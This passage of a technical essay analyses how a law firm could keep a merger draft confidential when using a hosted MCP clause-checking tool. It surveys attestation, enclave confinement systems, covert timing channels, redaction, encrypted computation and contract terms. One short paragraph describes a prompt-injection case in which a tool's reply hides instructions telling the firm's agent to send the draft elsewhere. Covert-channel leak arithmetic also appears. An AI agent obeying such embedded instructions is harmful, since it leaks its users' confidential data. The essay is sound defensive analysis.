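### Proving where a machine stands

One remedy is to add a signed statement about who holds the machine. The Ritual engineer compares the available schemes, as they stood in the first half of 2026:

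- Amazon's Nitro Enclaves produce attestation reports that Amazon itself signs, so a valid report also shows that the program runs on Amazon's machines. But Nitro has no memory encryption, and it doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.
- Microsoft's Azure adds a chain of certificates showing that a virtual machine runs in Azure. The hardware measures a layer of Microsoft's own software first, and outsiders can't confirm that the running layer matches the source code Microsoft has published.
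- Google had no such signature for its TDX and SEV-SNP virtual machines, though internal work was reportedly under way. Anyone could take Google's published firmware, run it elsewhere and produce a similar-looking report.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let any hosting company sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. Intel had published the specification but not the tools. AMD had announced nothing equivalent.
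- Proof of Cloud, a project of several blockchain companies, sends people to confirm which provider holds a given processor. This works even if the provider won't sign anything, but someone has to verify each processor individually.

These schemes help with the clause checker only if someone other than the operator signs. A signature from Amazon or Microsoft means the operator probably can't physically access the memory chips. Under Intel's scheme, an operator with its own servers could sign for them truthfully, and the firm would learn only that the operator has physical control of the machine.

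The server's location has become more important since July 2026, when research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden indicated that an attacker can divert an attested connection to a compromised machine without the client noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none stopped the diversion, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Meta's system for WhatsApp is among those affected. SC Media attributes the flaw to the protocol verifying the server's software but not its location.

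Proof of location doesn't protect against legal demands. A government can order a cloud host to hand over what it has and forbid it to tell the customer. The essay counts more than 11,000 American national security letters, one type of secret demand, in 2023. Protected hardware limits what the host can hand over, and the essay quotes a former Google engineer who considers its real purpose to be making forced disclosure too burdensome. The essay also speculates that chip makers keep the root keys of the processors they sell. If they do, a government that compelled both the chip maker and the host could get around the protection.

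### The sealed router

*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, published in June 2026, presents AEGIS, a router design that shows how much protected hardware can achieve when the program inside does very little. AEGIS puts only three functions inside an Amazon Nitro enclave: ending the client's encrypted connection, relaying the data unchanged, and holding the list of permitted destinations. Logins, billing and the choice of account stay on the operator's ordinary server, which never receives the text of a request.

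The list of destinations is part of the measured software. The operator's server can choose an approved destination by name, but it can't supply an address of its own. The enclave also stores nothing between requests, so the operator has no saved data to replace with an older copy. A small program on the user's side checks the measurement and releases the request only if every check passes.

The trusted relay has 851 lines of code, not counting the shared toolkit and base software. The researchers planted ten violations of its rules to see whether a reviewer could find them. One AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. By the researchers' broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, while a comparable gateway that also transforms requests has 10,434.

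For a small request, AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay without protection adds 3.7, so the protection accounts for about 2 milliseconds. The total delay rises to 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four. A 90-page contract in plain text is well under a megabyte, so its delay would be trivial compared with a model call of about a second.

The researchers say that the model company at the other end still reads everything and that the operator still sees the size and timing of traffic. They exclude from scope physical attacks and leaks through the processor's behavior, and the guarantee depends on someone having reviewed the code competently. Using Nitro also means trusting Amazon. This may be a good trade for a user who mainly distrusts the router's operator, because the operator is only Amazon's tenant and can't open the machine.

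This design doesn't transfer directly to the clause checker. A relay is easy to review because it must return every byte unchanged. A program that reads contracts has to transform its input, which takes more code and makes a deliberate leak harder to find. The forwarding version could still adopt the fixed list of destinations, so the firm would at least know where its draft can go.

### Private Cloud Compute and a commercial model service

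Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. By Apple's account, the servers keep no user data after they reply and have no remote login that would let its staff see that data. Apple publishes the software images in a public log, and a device encrypts its request only for servers that run a listed image. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service, which makes the system unusually consistent but also means that Apple itself vouches for the hardware that is supposed to keep Apple out. Few operators of hosted tools could build anything similar.

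Cohere, a company that sells language models, offers a service closer to what a small operator could use. The service, Model Vault Encrypted, runs models in confidential virtual machines on Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA graphics processors. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes it as in beta. A program on the customer's side verifies both processors before it sends anything, and encrypts each request so that only the attested machine can read it. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the service is meant to keep prompts and answers from the infrastructure provider, the model provider and Cohere itself.

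Cohere's *Remote Attestation* acknowledges that a risk remains, because Cohere writes the code that runs inside the hardware and that code can see the customer's plain text. To address this, Cohere publishes the source with reproducible builds. Customers also rely on NVIDIA's attestation service to check the graphics processor and, on Intel machines, on a verification service that Intel runs.

The forwarding version of the clause checker could send its extracts to a service like this instead of LexModel's ordinary server. That would largely prevent the model company's staff from reading the extracts, provided the checker verified the service properly. The checker's own code would still handle the draft first, so the law firm would still need a reason to trust whoever wrote that code.

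## Confining the operator's program inside protected hardware

The law firm would have a reason to trust the clause checker if a competent reviewer had read its code, but many operators want to keep their code secret. Several research systems therefore run the operator's program in a sandbox inside protected hardware. Both sides can inspect the sandbox, and the firm's client software uses attestation to verify it before sending the draft. The sandbox stops the operator's program from sending the draft to anyone but the firm, so nobody outside the operator's company has to read that program.

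Running the operator's program in a sandbox inside protected hardware is the closest technical equivalent to confinement on someone else's machine. The sandbox serves as Lampson's supervisor, and the hardware prevents the operator from altering the sandbox.

### Ryoan

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) presents such a system for services like tax preparation and genetic screening. The design assumes that the program's author and the machine's owner may work together to steal the user's data, as they could if the clause checker's operator owned its server. Everyone has to trust Ryoan itself and SGX, Intel's enclave technology.

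With Ryoan, a call to the clause checker would go like this:

1. The operator supplies the checker as a compiled program. A verifier goes through its machine instructions and rejects it if they could reach outside the program's own memory. The program also can't create new code while it runs.
2. SGX signs a measurement of Ryoan, and Ryoan checks the operator's signature on the checker. The client only needs to recognize Ryoan's measurement, which stays the same when the operator updates the checker.
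3. Before any draft arrives, the checker may use the network and the disk freely, for instance to load a library of standard clauses.
4. Ryoan reads in the whole draft and hands it to the checker. From then on, the checker can't make system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. Ryoan provides substitutes in protected memory, including a temporary file system.
5. Ryoan pads or cuts the reply to a length that depends only on the length of the input. Otherwise the checker could signal a secret through the size of its encrypted reply.
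6. Ryoan restores the checker's memory to its state before the draft arrived.

The last step is much faster than restarting the program. A virus scanner that Hunt and colleagues tested took 24 seconds to load its database but only about an eighth of a second to process an email.

The two sides agree in advance on a formula for the reply's length. A spam filter's reply, for example, is as long as the email plus a fixed amount for the rating. The clause checker's formula would have to allow for the longest plausible list of risky clauses, so a contract with two would produce as long a reply as a contract with forty.

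Ryoan can also confine programs from several companies that work on the same data. It does this with labels, which are sets of tags that show whose secrets a piece of data may contain. Suppose the checker passes extracts to a program from LexModel, the invented model company:

- The draft arrives with the firm's tag. Ryoan attaches the tag to the checker and to everything the checker produces.
- A program that carries someone else's tag is confined, and it can remove only its own tag. The extracts bring the firm's tag with them, so LexModel's program becomes confined too.
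- The checker's operator can add a tag of its own, which stops LexModel from revealing the checker's methods. A second program from the operator inspects the result and removes that tag.
- Ryoan removes the firm's tag when it returns the result to the firm over an encrypted connection.

The firm approves the map of programs beforehand. The map can't contain loops, because a loop would let a program read the same draft twice. The programs may run on different companies' machines.

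Hunt and colleagues tried Ryoan on four services and compared the running times with those on ordinary Linux.

| Service | Test load | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and virus filtering | 250 emails | 48% |
| Prediction of disease risk | 20,000 small health records | 419% |
| Image recognition | 12 images | 27% |
| French-to-English translation | 30 short paragraphs | 91% |

The health service slowed down most because each record needs only about a millisecond of work, so the fixed time spent buffering and resetting dominates. A clause checker that spends several seconds on a contract should be closer to the image case. All four figures are rough because Ryoan needed SGX features that weren't yet available, and the evaluation simulated the delays those features would cause.

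### Erebor

*Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025), a later system, shows that confinement can have much lower overhead. It puts a monitor of fewer than 5,000 lines of code inside a confidential virtual machine on a real Intel TDX server. The monitor takes the most sensitive powers away from the surrounding operating system. Once a client's data arrives, it kills the program if the program makes a system call.

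Erebor slowed five realistic services by 4.5% to 13.2%. The largest slowdown was for a language model with seven billion parameters, which suggests that a clause checker with a small model of its own could run this way. The tests used only ordinary processors, and the design leaves out graphics processors, which larger models need.

### MICA

In *Sharing is caring*, Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) present MICA, which restricts the channels around a program instead of the program itself. They object that developers have to recompile their programs for Ryoan's sandbox, and that its rules suit AI agents poorly because agents may write and run new code as they work. MICA runs each program in its own confidential virtual machine, and firmware underneath controls what that machine can exchange with others.

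Each virtual machine has a policy that lists its peers (the machines it communicates with) and its channels. The channels include memory it shares with its peers and memory the host can read. They also include transfers of control to the host, because a program could encode data in the details of a transfer. For each type of transfer, the policy specifies whether MICA should allow it, scrub the information it carries, or block it. MICA blocks any type the policy doesn't list.

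A policy can also forbid a peer to use host-readable memory or any channel the policy doesn't list. These conditions stop the checker from getting around its own restrictions by passing the draft to a less restricted peer. A peer that is allowed to use host-readable memory is called a gateway.

A virtual machine starts without restrictions and then uploads its policy. MICA cuts every host channel that the policy doesn't cover and compares the policy with those of the connected machines. If the policies conflict, MICA shuts down the new machine. Nobody can change a policy after MICA has accepted it.

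The firm's client can then request a group attestation, a single signed report that gives the measurement and policy of every machine in the group and lists the channels in use. The clause checker might run as a group of two machines, with a small gateway that handles the network and a checker whose only channel leads to the gateway. Someone would have to review the gateway's code, but not the checker's.

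Al Sadi and colleagues built four examples. In one, an AI agent can reach the internet only through a gateway with a fixed list of destinations. Two others add a local language model and a guardrail. The fourth moderates videos in stages, and each stage can read only from the one before it and write only to the one after. A compromised video encoder could therefore read the video but couldn't send it out.

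| Cost of MICA | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Additional code in the trusted firmware | 3,723 lines (7%) |
| Additional time to boot | 2–4% |
| Uploading and checking a policy | About 1.5 seconds |
| Attesting a group of two | 246 milliseconds |
| Attesting a group of three | 598 milliseconds |

Most of this overhead arises only during setup. Afterwards, messages between the machines travel 2.5 to 14.5 times faster than encrypted messages through the host's memory. But few Arm chips with the necessary protection are available yet, so the researchers measured speed on a single-board computer that approximates one and ran the four examples in an emulator. MICA also requires all the machines in a group to be on the same physical server.

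### Lampson's rules and the mechanisms that enforce them

Ryoan has a mechanism for each of Lampson's rules, and MICA has one for most of them.

| Lampson's rule | Ryoan | MICA |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nothing from one call to the next | Resets the program's memory and allows no permanent storage | No mechanism for this |
| Make no outside calls | Blocks system calls once the input has arrived | Blocks every channel that the policy doesn't list |
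| Transitivity: call only trusted or confined programs | Labels that follow the data | Conditions on each peer's own channels |
| Masking: the caller determines what outsiders can observe | An agreed formula for the reply's length | Scrubbed or blocked transitions to the host |
| Enforcement by a trusted supervisor | The sandbox, inside an SGX enclave | The firmware beneath the virtual machines |

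The gap in the first row matters for a tool with many customers. A checker under MICA could store Halden's price and include it in its reply to the next customer, who might be the operator under another name. To prevent this, the operator would have to start a fresh checker for each customer, and the gateway would have to enforce the separation.

Billing needs a separate rule, because a charge for processing time would let the checker encode data in the bill. If the operator instead charges for the number and length of the documents, the firm can compute the bill itself, as with Lampson's purchase orders.

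All of these mechanisms depend on a correct sandbox. *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Containers* (2025) examined verifiers that do a similar job to Ryoan's and found that they failed to properly check direct jumps, which are instructions to continue at a fixed address in memory. A malicious program could use this flaw to take over the enclave, and the attestation would still be valid because the flawed sandbox would have the expected measurement. Physical attacks on the hardware could also let an operator forge the attestation of a sandbox that it isn't running.

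### How much response times can reveal

Ryoan, Erebor and MICA don't close timing channels or channels through the processor's hardware. The machine's owner can't read the encrypted reply but can see when it leaves. A malicious checker could therefore signal the owner by delaying its reply.

If the owner can tell k different response times apart, each request can carry log₂ k bits. A secret of B bits then takes

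n = B / log₂ k

requests, rounded up. With two response times, a quick reply could mean 0 and a slow one 1. The price in the Halden draft is a whole number of millions below 512, so it fits into nine bits.

| Distinguishable response times (k) | Bits per request | Requests for the price (9 bits) | Requests for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 256 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 86 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1 | 26 |

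These figures assume no noise, that every request contains the secret, and that the checker has the position of the next bits to send. Ryoan's reset makes the last assumption harder to meet because it erases any count the checker keeps. But the operator might get around this by starting a new copy of the checker for each request and giving it the next position before the draft arrives.

Noise slows the channel but does not close it. If the owner misreads one reply in ten, each signal with two possible values carries at most about 0.53 bits, and sending the key takes at least about 480 requests.

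The whole draft is much harder to leak this way. Ninety pages of 3,000 characters each, compressed to two bits per character, come to 540,000 bits. Eight possible response times convey three bits per request, so leaking the draft would take 180,000 requests. Ryoan's limit of one signal per request therefore protects the full text quite well, but it does little to protect a short secret such as a price, which may be what a trader wants most.

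The simplest remedy is to make every reply take the same time, so that k is 1 and log₂ k is zero. But each contract would then take as long as the slowest one, and Hunt and colleagues left the implementation for later work. Allowing a few standard durations would waste less time but leave a small leak.

Hardware channels are a bigger problem because the checker can use them many times during one request. It could access one part of memory to signal a 0 and another to signal a 1, while the machine's owner watches which parts are in use. At an assumed 10,000 bits per second, the compressed draft would leak in under a minute. Renting the server doesn't necessarily prevent this, because under Erebor the operator's own operating system shares the processor's caches with the sandbox and might be able to pick up the signal without the cloud host's help.

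Lee, Drean and colleagues (*IOValve*, 2025) argue that these fast channels effectively cancel the guarantees of existing sandboxes. They propose drawing the boundary around a whole computer. A separate network card, with its own processor and memory, handles all of the computer's traffic. It sends encrypted packets of equal size at fixed intervals and fills the gaps with dummy data, so an observer on the network sees the same stream whatever the program does.

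IOValve added between 1.4% and 5.1% overhead in tests that included training and running language models. But the user needs entire machines and has to control the network card. These requirements suit a company that rents a cluster to train a model better than a law firm that sends one contract to a shared service. Lee and colleagues also assume that the data center's owner won't tamper with the equipment, so IOValve wouldn't protect the firm from an operator that owns the data center.

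The reply can also cause a leak on the firm's side. A confined checker could return a clause list with hidden instructions for the firm's agent, such as a request to send the draft to another tool. Confinement on the server can't stop that, because the agent is allowed to read the reply. The client needs its own limits on what the agent sends elsewhere.

### The three versions of the clause checker

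The computing version is the best fit. It receives one document, works in memory and returns one list. Everything it needs, such as a language model or a collection of sample clauses, has to be in memory before the draft arrives. Ryoan can't read from disk after that, because the operating system would be able to observe the pattern of file reads. An operator with a very large legal database might be able to split it among several confined programs.

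The storing version breaks Ryoan's ban on keeping data. The easiest solution is for the firm's client to store draft 4 and send it with draft 5 the following week, which turns the storing version into the computing version. With MICA, a gateway could instead encrypt the draft and store it on disk, much as the gateway in the video example does with finished videos. The firm would then depend on the gateway to manage the keys properly and return the draft only to the firm.

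The forwarding version works only if the recipient also takes part. If LexModel supplied its model as a confined program, neither LexModel nor the checker's operator would receive the draft. Under Ryoan, the model could stay on LexModel's own machines, but under MICA it would have to run on the same server as the checker.

If LexModel refuses, a gateway can still limit where the checker sends data, but it can't reliably limit what information the checker sends. A checker allowed to query a legal database could encode the price in its search terms, and the database's owner might be working with the operator. The firm would therefore have to trust the owner of every approved destination.

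### Why an operator might accept or refuse

Operators have good reasons to accept confinement. They can keep their code secret, which avoids the deadlock that Miller described. They may also win customers who couldn't otherwise use the service, such as hospitals and banks with strict data rules. Zhang and colleagues cite American health privacy law and the European Union's data protection law as reasons to offer such protection.

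The objections are mostly practical. An operator that can't see drafts can't study the ones that made its checker fail, collect usage statistics about their contents or train a better model on them. Crash reports have to stay inside the sandbox or leave out the customer's data. Developers have to adapt the program, and a fixed reply time would slow the service for everyone.

An operator that earns money from its customers' data would also refuse. Zhang and colleagues consider this a realistic danger. But a refusal is only weak evidence of bad intentions, because an honest operator has many other reasons to refuse.

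### What is available today

No public host of MCP tools appears to offer this kind of confinement, although a small or private one might. Microsoft has a related service that comes fairly close. Slides from Microsoft (2022) describe "confidential clean rooms", in which untrusted business software runs in sandboxed containers and a trusted proxy checks the data going in and out. The customer's data can't leave, and the provider's model stays secret. A clause checker could use the same design.

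The current product is narrower. According to Microsoft's *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms*, it is in limited preview, and customers shouldn't use it in production or for personal data. It runs database queries, and every organization whose data a query uses has to approve it first. Participants can therefore read the code, so the service doesn't solve the problem of a secret program. Customers who want to run other kinds of software can apply separately.

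Existing MCP projects protect other parts of the process. The CoBrowser project's attestable MCP server shows which code is running, but someone still has to read that code. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) describes a gateway, in developer preview since June, that runs inside protected hardware and checks an agent's tool calls against written rules. It could block a call that would send the draft to an unapproved tool, but it has no control over a draft that it lets through, because the tool's server is outside the protected hardware. Siddique's *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (2026) lists attestation of the tool server as later work, though even that would identify the checker's code without confining it.

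An operator could perhaps build a confined service without waiting for its cloud host to make changes. Zhang and colleagues designed Erebor to run on a rented virtual machine with the host's existing software. But Erebor is a research prototype, and the firm's client would also need to recognize Erebor's measurement and refuse to send the draft to anything else.

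## Withholding or encrypting data before it leaves the client

The law firm can change what its own client software sends without waiting for an operator to adopt a research prototype. This is the only control on a hosted tool that stays wholly with the user. If the software withholds the price, the clause checker's operator can't leak it, and neither can the cloud host, a subcontractor or an intruder. But the checker also can't analyze any data the software withholds.

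### Sending less, renaming and splitting

Minimization means leaving out whatever the tool doesn't need. Pseudonymization means replacing names and figures with invented ones and putting the real ones back when the reply arrives. Splitting means dividing the material among several operators so that none receives all of it.

| Method | What the client would send | What could still identify the deal |
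|---|---|---|
| Minimization | The termination clause, the definitions it uses and the question | The names in those clauses and the 31 March deadline |
| Pseudonymization | The whole draft, with "Company A will acquire Company B for $100 million" | Descriptions of the two businesses, warehouse addresses, dates |
| Splitting | The termination clause to one checker and the price terms to another | The clues in each part, and the firm's account with both operators |

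The lawyer only wants to know whether Halden can back out, so sending five pages might be enough. But the client has to choose those pages, and it could miss a definition on page 70 that extends the deadline. A client that could reliably find every relevant passage would be doing much of the checker's job.

When the client pseudonymizes a draft, it has to change the figures consistently. Suppose the draft includes a break-up fee of $12.36 million, which is 3% of the price. If the client changes the price to $100 million and leaves the fee alone, the fee becomes more than 12% of the price, and the checker will probably flag it as a risk. Even if the figures are consistent, the operator may still be able to identify the buyer, because few freight companies could afford a large cold-storage business, fewer still use this law firm, and the access token identifies the firm.

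Splitting works badly for contracts because their clauses refer to one another. The operators might share a cloud host or an analytics company that could put the parts back together. The agent itself can also undo the split. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests agents on tasks in which a sensitive conclusion follows only from the combined results of several tools. If the firm's agent draws such a conclusion and includes it in its next call, the operator receiving that call gets information the client had tried to split among several.

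### Experiments on rewriting tool calls

By default, agents tend to send tools too much data. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, gave three models 20 everyday tasks, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained sensitive information that the tool didn't need. Explicit privacy instructions reduced that share to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama-3.3-70B. These models are old, and current ones may behave differently.

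Li and Xu then built a program that rewrites each call before it leaves the client. It deletes optional fields, makes values vaguer, shortens them or substitutes invented ones. To measure the effect, they gave each call a privacy cost, which adds up over all the sensitive items in it:

cost = Σ s × e × n

Here s is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4, and e is the exposure, from 0.2 for a program on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data contract. n is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. For a weather request that includes a cancer hospital's name, street address and ZIP code, the formula gives 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. Changing the location to "New York, NY" reduces the total to zero.

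They compared several methods on 60 scripted tasks:

| Method | Reduction in privacy cost | Tasks whose calls stayed valid |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy instructions to the model (simulated, best version) | 33.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary detection of personal data | 27.6% | 100% |
| Blocking every call with highly sensitive data | 73.2% | 3% |
| ToolMinimize | 73.6% | 100% |

On 307 calls from live models, ToolMinimize reduced the measured exposure of sensitive data by 81% to 92%. However, removing data can leave a call valid but useless. When Li and Xu ran 20 complete tasks against mock services, only 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests from which the program had removed the addresses. The reductions also count only the items that the program detects, and anything it misses goes to the operator unchanged. Its basic version found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as phone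 numbers and email addresses, and adding name-recognition software raised that to 73.9%.

Redaction can also make the answers worse. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) compared a small model's answers to original prompts with its answers to the same prompts after placeholders had replaced identifying details. A judge model preferred the answers to the originals 78% of the time for prompts with personal data and 80% for prompts with secrets such as credentials. These figures are rough because there were only 50 prompts of each kind, but a lawyer would probably notice a loss of that size.

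Company secrets are harder to redact than phone numbers because they often lie in the meaning of a passage. *RedacBench* (2026), a benchmark for redacting personal and organizational secrets, notes that existing methods often miss such information or remove too much. A sentence about "the only refrigerated terminal in the port" contains no name but could identify Orrin to anyone in the trade.

An operator can also infer a lot from an ordinary call. In *IntentMiner*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models guess the user's purpose in a set of synthetic dialogues from what a curious operator would see: the tool's description, the arguments and the result, but not the conversation. The best model's guesses matched the original request about 85% of the time, as judged by three other models.

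Leaving out any one of the three sources lowered the match by 14% to 22%, so hiding the arguments alone would not have concealed most users' purposes. One user had asked about the languages of Brazil. Without the arguments, the attacker's model no longer named Brazil, but it still inferred that the user wanted a country's languages and was interested in Portuguese, because the tool's result mentioned Portuguese.

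Yao and colleagues suggest sending decoy requests or using a trusted relay that hides who is asking. For the law firm, decoys would mean paying for checks on invented mergers, and a relay would be one more party to trust.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. The client encrypts its data and keeps the key. The operator adds and multiplies the encrypted values and returns an encrypted result, which only the client can decrypt. The operator can read all of the machine's memory without learning what the client's data contains.

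*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) to run a language model with eight billion parameters on encrypted text. The server's operator can still see the length of the text, how long the work takes, who sent the request and when. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol. An operator that ran a different calculation could return a wrong answer, and the encryption wouldn't reveal it.

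Language models are a poor fit for this method. The encryption scheme supports little besides addition and multiplication, so programmers have to approximate the model's other functions with polynomials. An encrypted value can also go through only a limited number of multiplications before the program has to run a slow step to allow more.

The technique is getting faster. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues needed 366.4 seconds to process 128 tokens on one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same number of private tokens on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Those times cover only reading the input. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports that writing the answer takes between 1.3 and 6.8 minutes per token on a graphics processor.

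The Halden draft has about 270,000 characters, or perhaps 67,500 tokens. If reading time grew in proportion to length, You and colleagues' system would need almost four hours on eight H100s to read it. Writing a 300-token list of risky clauses at *ROSETTA*'s speeds would take between 6.5 and 34 hours. The real times would be longer, because part of a language model's computation grows faster than the length of the text.

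Secure multiparty computation spreads the work over several computers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a way for parties with private inputs to compute an agreed function together while revealing nothing beyond its result. A common technique splits each number into random-looking shares.

Suppose the client wants two servers to add the price, $412 million, to Orrin's debt of $90 million. The client and servers drop the thousands from every sum, so the client can split 412 into 731 and 681, which add up to 1,412. It splits 90 into 245 and 845 in the same way. One server receives 731 and 245 and returns 976. The other receives 681 and 845 and returns 526. The client adds these to get 1,502 and drops the thousand, which leaves the correct total of 502. Each server has seen only random numbers, but the two could recover both figures by combining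 the numbers they received.

Addition takes this little work, but multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages, and a language model needs an enormous number of multiplications. Allen and colleagues cite about five minutes per token for a model with seven billion parameters, though that figure comes from PUMA, an older system. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of both homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation at two to four orders of magnitude. The parties can also see the timing and volume of the messages, and the result may reveal private inputs. For example, if two companies compute the sum of their bids, each can subtract its own and learn the other's.

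### Looking up a record without revealing which one

Private information retrieval lets a client fetch a database entry without revealing which one it requested (Arunachalaramanan, Chen and Ren's 2026 tutorial, *Private Information Retrieval*). The simplest version uses two servers, each holding a copy of the database, and the exclusive-or operation (⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match.

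Suppose the law firm wants Orrin's risk code from a database of four companies. The client flips a coin for each record and sends the resulting list of ones and zeros to server A. It sends server B the same list with only the digit at Orrin's position changed.

| Record | Risk code | List for server A | List for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aldgate Rail | 0110 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Brisco Foods | 1011 | 0 | 0 |
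| 3. Orrin Cold Storage | 1101 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Tarn Shipping | 0011 | 1 | 1 |

Each server combines the records marked 1 on its list:

- Server A returns 0110 ⊕ 0011 = 0101.
- Server B returns 0110 ⊕ 1101 ⊕ 0011 = 1000.
- The client computes 0101 ⊕ 1000 = 1101, which is Orrin's code.

Records 1 and 4 are in both answers and cancel out, because any record combined with itself gives zero. Each list alone is equally likely to be any of 16 patterns, whichever company the firm is interested in. But the two lists differ only at Orrin's position, so the servers could compare them and learn that the firm is interested in Orrin.

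The method therefore depends on the servers not colluding. Mwaisela, Felber and colleagues (2025), in *IM-PIR*, say this is often a credible assumption when independent organizations run the servers under separate contracts and audits, but *ZipPIR* (2026) says it can be hard to ensure in practice. A legal publisher would have to give its whole database to an independent company, and the law firm could not tell if the two compared lists.

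Each server also has to process the whole database for every query, since skipping a record would reveal that the client didn't want it. Mwaisela and colleagues found that a query on a 4 GB database took about three seconds of server time on an ordinary processor.

Homomorphic encryption can remove the need for a second server. The client sends an encrypted list with a 1 at Orrin's position and zeros elsewhere. The server multiplies each record by the matching encrypted entry and adds the results, which gives an encrypted copy of Orrin's record. *High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators* (Kim, 2026) reports that one such query on a 1 GB database took 13.9 milliseconds on 16 processor cores, with 192 KB sent and 112 KB received. At that speed, it may no longer be worth relying on two servers not to collude.

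The server operator can still see that a query took place, when, and from which account. The number of queries can also reveal information. When Kim used the system to check web links against a list of phishing sites, the client always sent six requests per link, adding random ones when fewer were needed.

Apple already uses these techniques in consumer products. *Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale* (Rishi and Mughees, 2025) lists caller identification, information about businesses in Mail, and Enhanced Visual Search, which recognizes landmarks in photos. According to Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*, the device sends an encrypted numerical summary of the image, and the server compares it with a list of landmarks and returns an encrypted match. Apple also adds fake information to mask the requests.

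Rishi and Mughees give the system's target speed as tens of thousands of queries per second, with less than a megabyte of communication. *Wally* (2024) reports more than 25,000 queries per second for a similar private search. Apple has released its encryption library for other developers, but users still rely on Apple's own software to encrypt the query properly.

### Which tools can work this way

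Lookups suit these methods best, followed by short, fixed calculations on numbers. A tool that checks a company's name against a sanctions list could use private retrieval today, if its operator agreed to offer it.

The clause checker would need a different design, such as one where the client privately fetches standard termination clauses from the operator's library and compares them with the draft on the firm's own computer. Kim tested something similar by retrieving Wikipedia passages for a language model. The model still needs the question as input, so the user must run the model or trust whoever does. The operator might also object, because Kim's method doesn't stop customers from collecting the library piece by piece.

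In the storing version, the client can protect draft 4 with ordinary encryption before uploading it, and keep the key. The operator then provides only storage, and the firm has to compare the draft with draft 5 on its own side. In the forwarding version, the checker cannot pass on to LexModel anything the client withholds from it.

A tool that acts in the user's name usually needs the real details. If the firm uses a hosted tool to file a merger notice, the competition authority must be able to see who is merging. Li and Xu found that travel bookings had the highest privacy cost after rewriting, because an airline needs the passenger's name. Multiparty computation can still help protect the credential. In threshold signing, which commercial custody services for cryptocurrency already use, several parties each hold part of a signing key, and a set number of them must cooperate to sign. The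 firm could keep a part that every signature requires, so the operator couldn't sign a filing alone, though it would still read the filing.

The methods also differ in what the user has to trust:

| Method | What the user relies on |
|---|---|
| Minimization and pseudonymization | The client's judgment about what gives the deal away |
| Homomorphic encryption and single-server retrieval | The encryption scheme and the client's software |
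| Multiparty computation and two-server retrieval | The client's software, and servers that don't pool what they hold |
| Protected hardware | The chip maker, whoever can physically reach the machine, and whoever reviewed the code |

Homomorphic encryption protects data even from an operator that attaches a device to the server's memory, as the attackers did in TEE.fail. But it slows computation by a factor of a hundred or more, far more than the largest slowdown that Schambach and colleagues measured for protected hardware. Of these methods, only protected hardware is therefore fast enough to use today and also lets a tool read all 90 pages of the draft.

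## Contractual data terms: promises, remedies and deterrence

Few operators offer protected hardware, and the clause checker can't work on encrypted text at a useful speed, so the law firm will probably have to send the draft in readable form and rely on the operator's promises. Data terms are contract clauses on what an operator may collect, keep, use and pass on. They can make a leak costly for the operator and may entitle the firm to compensation, but they don't prevent one. Their effect depends largely on who promised what to whom.

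### Three contracts

If the firm uses an agent from a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic, three contracts affect the draft.

| Parties | Usual documents | Effect on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| The firm and the agent's vendor | Terms of service | The vendor sends the draft to the tool on the firm's instructions and takes no responsibility for it afterwards |
| The vendor and the operator | Developer or directory terms | The operator promises the vendor to limit what it collects or uses |
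| The firm and the operator | The operator's terms and privacy policy, or a negotiated contract | Whatever the operator offers or the firm can negotiate |

The contract with the vendor gives the firm very little. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, a user who enables an app (OpenAI's name for a connection to an outside tool) instructs OpenAI to send it the relevant parts of the user's content. The tool's own terms then apply, and OpenAI accepts no responsibility for the data unless it owns the tool. OpenAI warns users in capital letters to enable an app only if they trust the application behind it and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) advises businesses to treat anything they send to a custom MCP server as shared externally.

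Anthropic takes a similar position. The *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces a clause in Anthropic's consumer terms that leaves outside services and integrations at the user's own risk. Under the same terms, users promise Anthropic that they have the rights needed to share their material with others. If Halden has agreed with Orrin not to show the draft to outside companies, a lawyer who sends it to the checker from a personal account could break both that agreement and the promise to Anthropic.

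The stricter promises are in the contract between the vendor and the operator. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) allow a developer to collect, use, store or transmit a request only as necessary to answer it, follow its instructions or comply with the law. An operator that sold the Halden draft would clearly break this rule, which still applies after the contract ends. Anthropic has terms for developers who list tools in its directory and a separate policy on what those tools may do.

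| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
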